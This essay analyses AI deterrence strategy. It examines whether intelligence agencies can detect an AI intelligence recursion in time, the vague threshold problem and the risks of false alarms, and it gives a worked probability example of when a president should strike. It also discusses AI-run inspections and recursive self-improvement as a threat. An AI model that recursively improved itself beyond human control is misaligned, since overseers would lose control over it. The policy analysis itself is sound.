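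"Superintelligence Strategy" gives priority to deterring what it calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Deterrence works only if an intelligence service detects the recursion in time to stop it and is confident enough for leaders to risk retaliation. Both sides also have to recognize the same threshold, since a government can't deliberately stay below one it doesn't know about.

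### Can anyone see the line in time?

Critics doubt that intelligence services can meet these conditions. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states can watch chips and data centers but may miss a new algorithm. Progress may also come in sudden bursts at many scattered labs. David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that recursive self-improvement could take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond.

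*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. But even months might be too short. Suppose that a source reports the recursion two months after it begins, the agencies take two months to agree on what it means, and the president and the saboteurs need another month. The sabotage would then come five months after the recursion began, which is a month before superintelligence if the recursion takes six months, but a month too late if it takes four.

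A separate problem is how confident officials can be in the judgment. Arnold gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their scheme. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a government that has prepared cyberattacks and promised to use them can act on a mistaken report faster than one that hasn't.

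They also propose inspections, including by AI systems that would report only whether a data center was following the rules. The threat of sabotage might persuade governments to accept inspectors, but negotiating the terms could take years. Until then, both sides would depend on spies, and Arnold notes that a spy who learns how close a lab is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it. The lab's government could therefore easily mistake monitoring for an attempt to win the race.

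The threshold is the weakest part of the scheme. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no line as clear as a nuclear attack, which everyone would recognize. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" is too vague to be the threshold and say that recursion would be a better one. They add that vague threats can still work. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "devastating", and no rival has tested the threat.

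That comparison is not very reassuring, because a country notices when its power grid fails, whereas a recursion could begin inside a data center with no outward sign. Labs also approach full automation gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja define recursion as fully autonomous research, so a lab that had automated 95 percent of its research would still be doing only what is permitted, though it would perhaps be only weeks from full automation.

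They compare their scheme to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The comparison is apt, but it shows a weakness in the scheme. The agencies' threshold for Iran was a decision to build a bomb. Trump attacked even though the agencies judged that Iran had not made that decision. A rival has less reason to stay below a threshold if it expects to be attacked either way.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better AI could make labs very hard to hack or infiltrate. Missiles would then be the only way left to stop a rival, which would make every error in intelligence more dangerous.

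### The two errors

In a false alarm, the agencies report that China's AI is recursively improving itself when it isn't, and the president attacks a data center that was only running AI models for customers. China retaliates, and the United States has started a conflict with a nuclear power over a threat that didn't exist. It might never learn of the mistake, since the attack could destroy the evidence. If the agencies instead miss a real program, the president learns of it when the rival announces or uses it, by which time sabotage may be useless.

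Chinese agencies can make the same errors about American labs. Since the United States is ahead, an American project may be the first to alarm a rival. The main example Hendrycks and colleagues give is a US government project to build superintelligence, which they expect China to try to stop.

People disagree strongly about how bad it would be to miss a rival's AGI program. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that AGI is unlikely to let one nuclear power safely disarm another. If he is right, the United States could miss a Chinese program, fall badly behind and still deter an invasion.

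*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first state to control AGI dominates all others. To show why that would be less stable than a nuclear standoff, it first calculates when a nuclear first strike breaks even:

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0

Here V is the value of winning, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of the strike. If D is 100 and I is 10, a strike with a 50 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if V exceeds 120. With a 10 percent chance, V must exceed 1,000. If a nuclear power can reliably retaliate, π is very low, so its enemy does better to wait. In the paper's model of AGI, waiting is no longer safe, because the loser can't retaliate. That result depends heavily on the assumption that Fearon rejects.

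### How error rates change the decision

Suppose a president thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a Chinese lab has begun recursive self-improvement. Suppose also that the agencies would raise the alarm 80 percent of the time if it had, and 10 percent of the time if it hadn't. (All these figures are invented.) In 1,000 such situations, the lab would have begun in 50. The agencies would catch 40 of those and miss 10, and would raise 95 false alarms in the other 950. Only 40 of their 135 alarms, about 30 percent, would be right.

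Whether the president should attack depends on the stakes. Let a rival's success cost the United States 100 units and an attack cost 20, mainly because of the risk of war. If an attack has a 50 percent chance of stopping a real program, it is worthwhile only when

probability that the program is real × 0.5 × 100 > 20

The probability therefore has to be above 40 percent to justify an attack, and an alarm does not raise it that far. If the agencies cut their false alarm rate from 10 percent to 2 percent, 40 of 59 alarms (68 percent) would be right, and the president should attack.

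The table shows how much also depends on what the president believed beforehand. The agencies catch 80 percent of real programs in every case.

| President's belief before the report | After an alarm, with 10% false alarms | After an alarm, with 2% false alarms | After no alarm, with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 29% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| 30% | 77% | 94% | 9% |

A president who put the chance of a rival AGI at 30 percent before any alarm would attack after one, while a president who started at 1 percent would never attack. The agencies' accuracy changes the decision only for a president between the two. Executives, essays and news reports help set that initial estimate, so they could matter as much as the secret report.

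Catching more programs doesn't make an alarm much more likely to be right. If the agencies caught 95 percent of them instead of 80, with the false alarm rate still at 10 percent, an alarm would be right 33 percent of the time instead of 30. Analysts embarrassed by a surprise might also start reporting weaker signs. If that raised the false alarm rate to 30 percent, an alarm would be right only 14 percent of the time, and the president would have less reason to act on it even though the agencies would miss fewer programs.

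Responses with smaller downsides need less evidence. If covert sabotage has a downside of 5 units and works as well as an attack, it is worthwhile when the chance that the program exists is above 10 percent. The alarm that put that chance at 30 percent would then justify sabotage but not missiles. The agencies officially call a 30 percent chance "unlikely", so a president could have good reason to sabotage a program that the analysts said probably didn't exist. But the downside may be much larger than 5 units if China discovers the sabotage and retaliates.

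The president could also wait for a second report. If it agreed with the first, had the same error rates, and was independent of it, the probability would rise from 30 to 77 percent. Waiting a month could prevent a needless war, but it could also use up the last month in which sabotage would work. The choice depends on how long recursive self-improvement would take, which nobody knows.

Nobody knows the error rates, because the agencies have no confirmed case of a foreign AGI program to check their warnings against. A president would have to guess how much to trust the warnings. A careful briefer could at least explain how the decision would change if false alarms were more common than the agencies think.

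Some researchers would rather reduce the damage from a missed program. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. In the example, if preparation halved the harm from a rival's success from 100 units to 50, the president would need to be 80 percent sure before attacking, so the 68 percent alarm would no longer be enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies similar reasoning to rivals' decisions. If the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their existence, they would have less reason to attack American labs because of a mistaken report.
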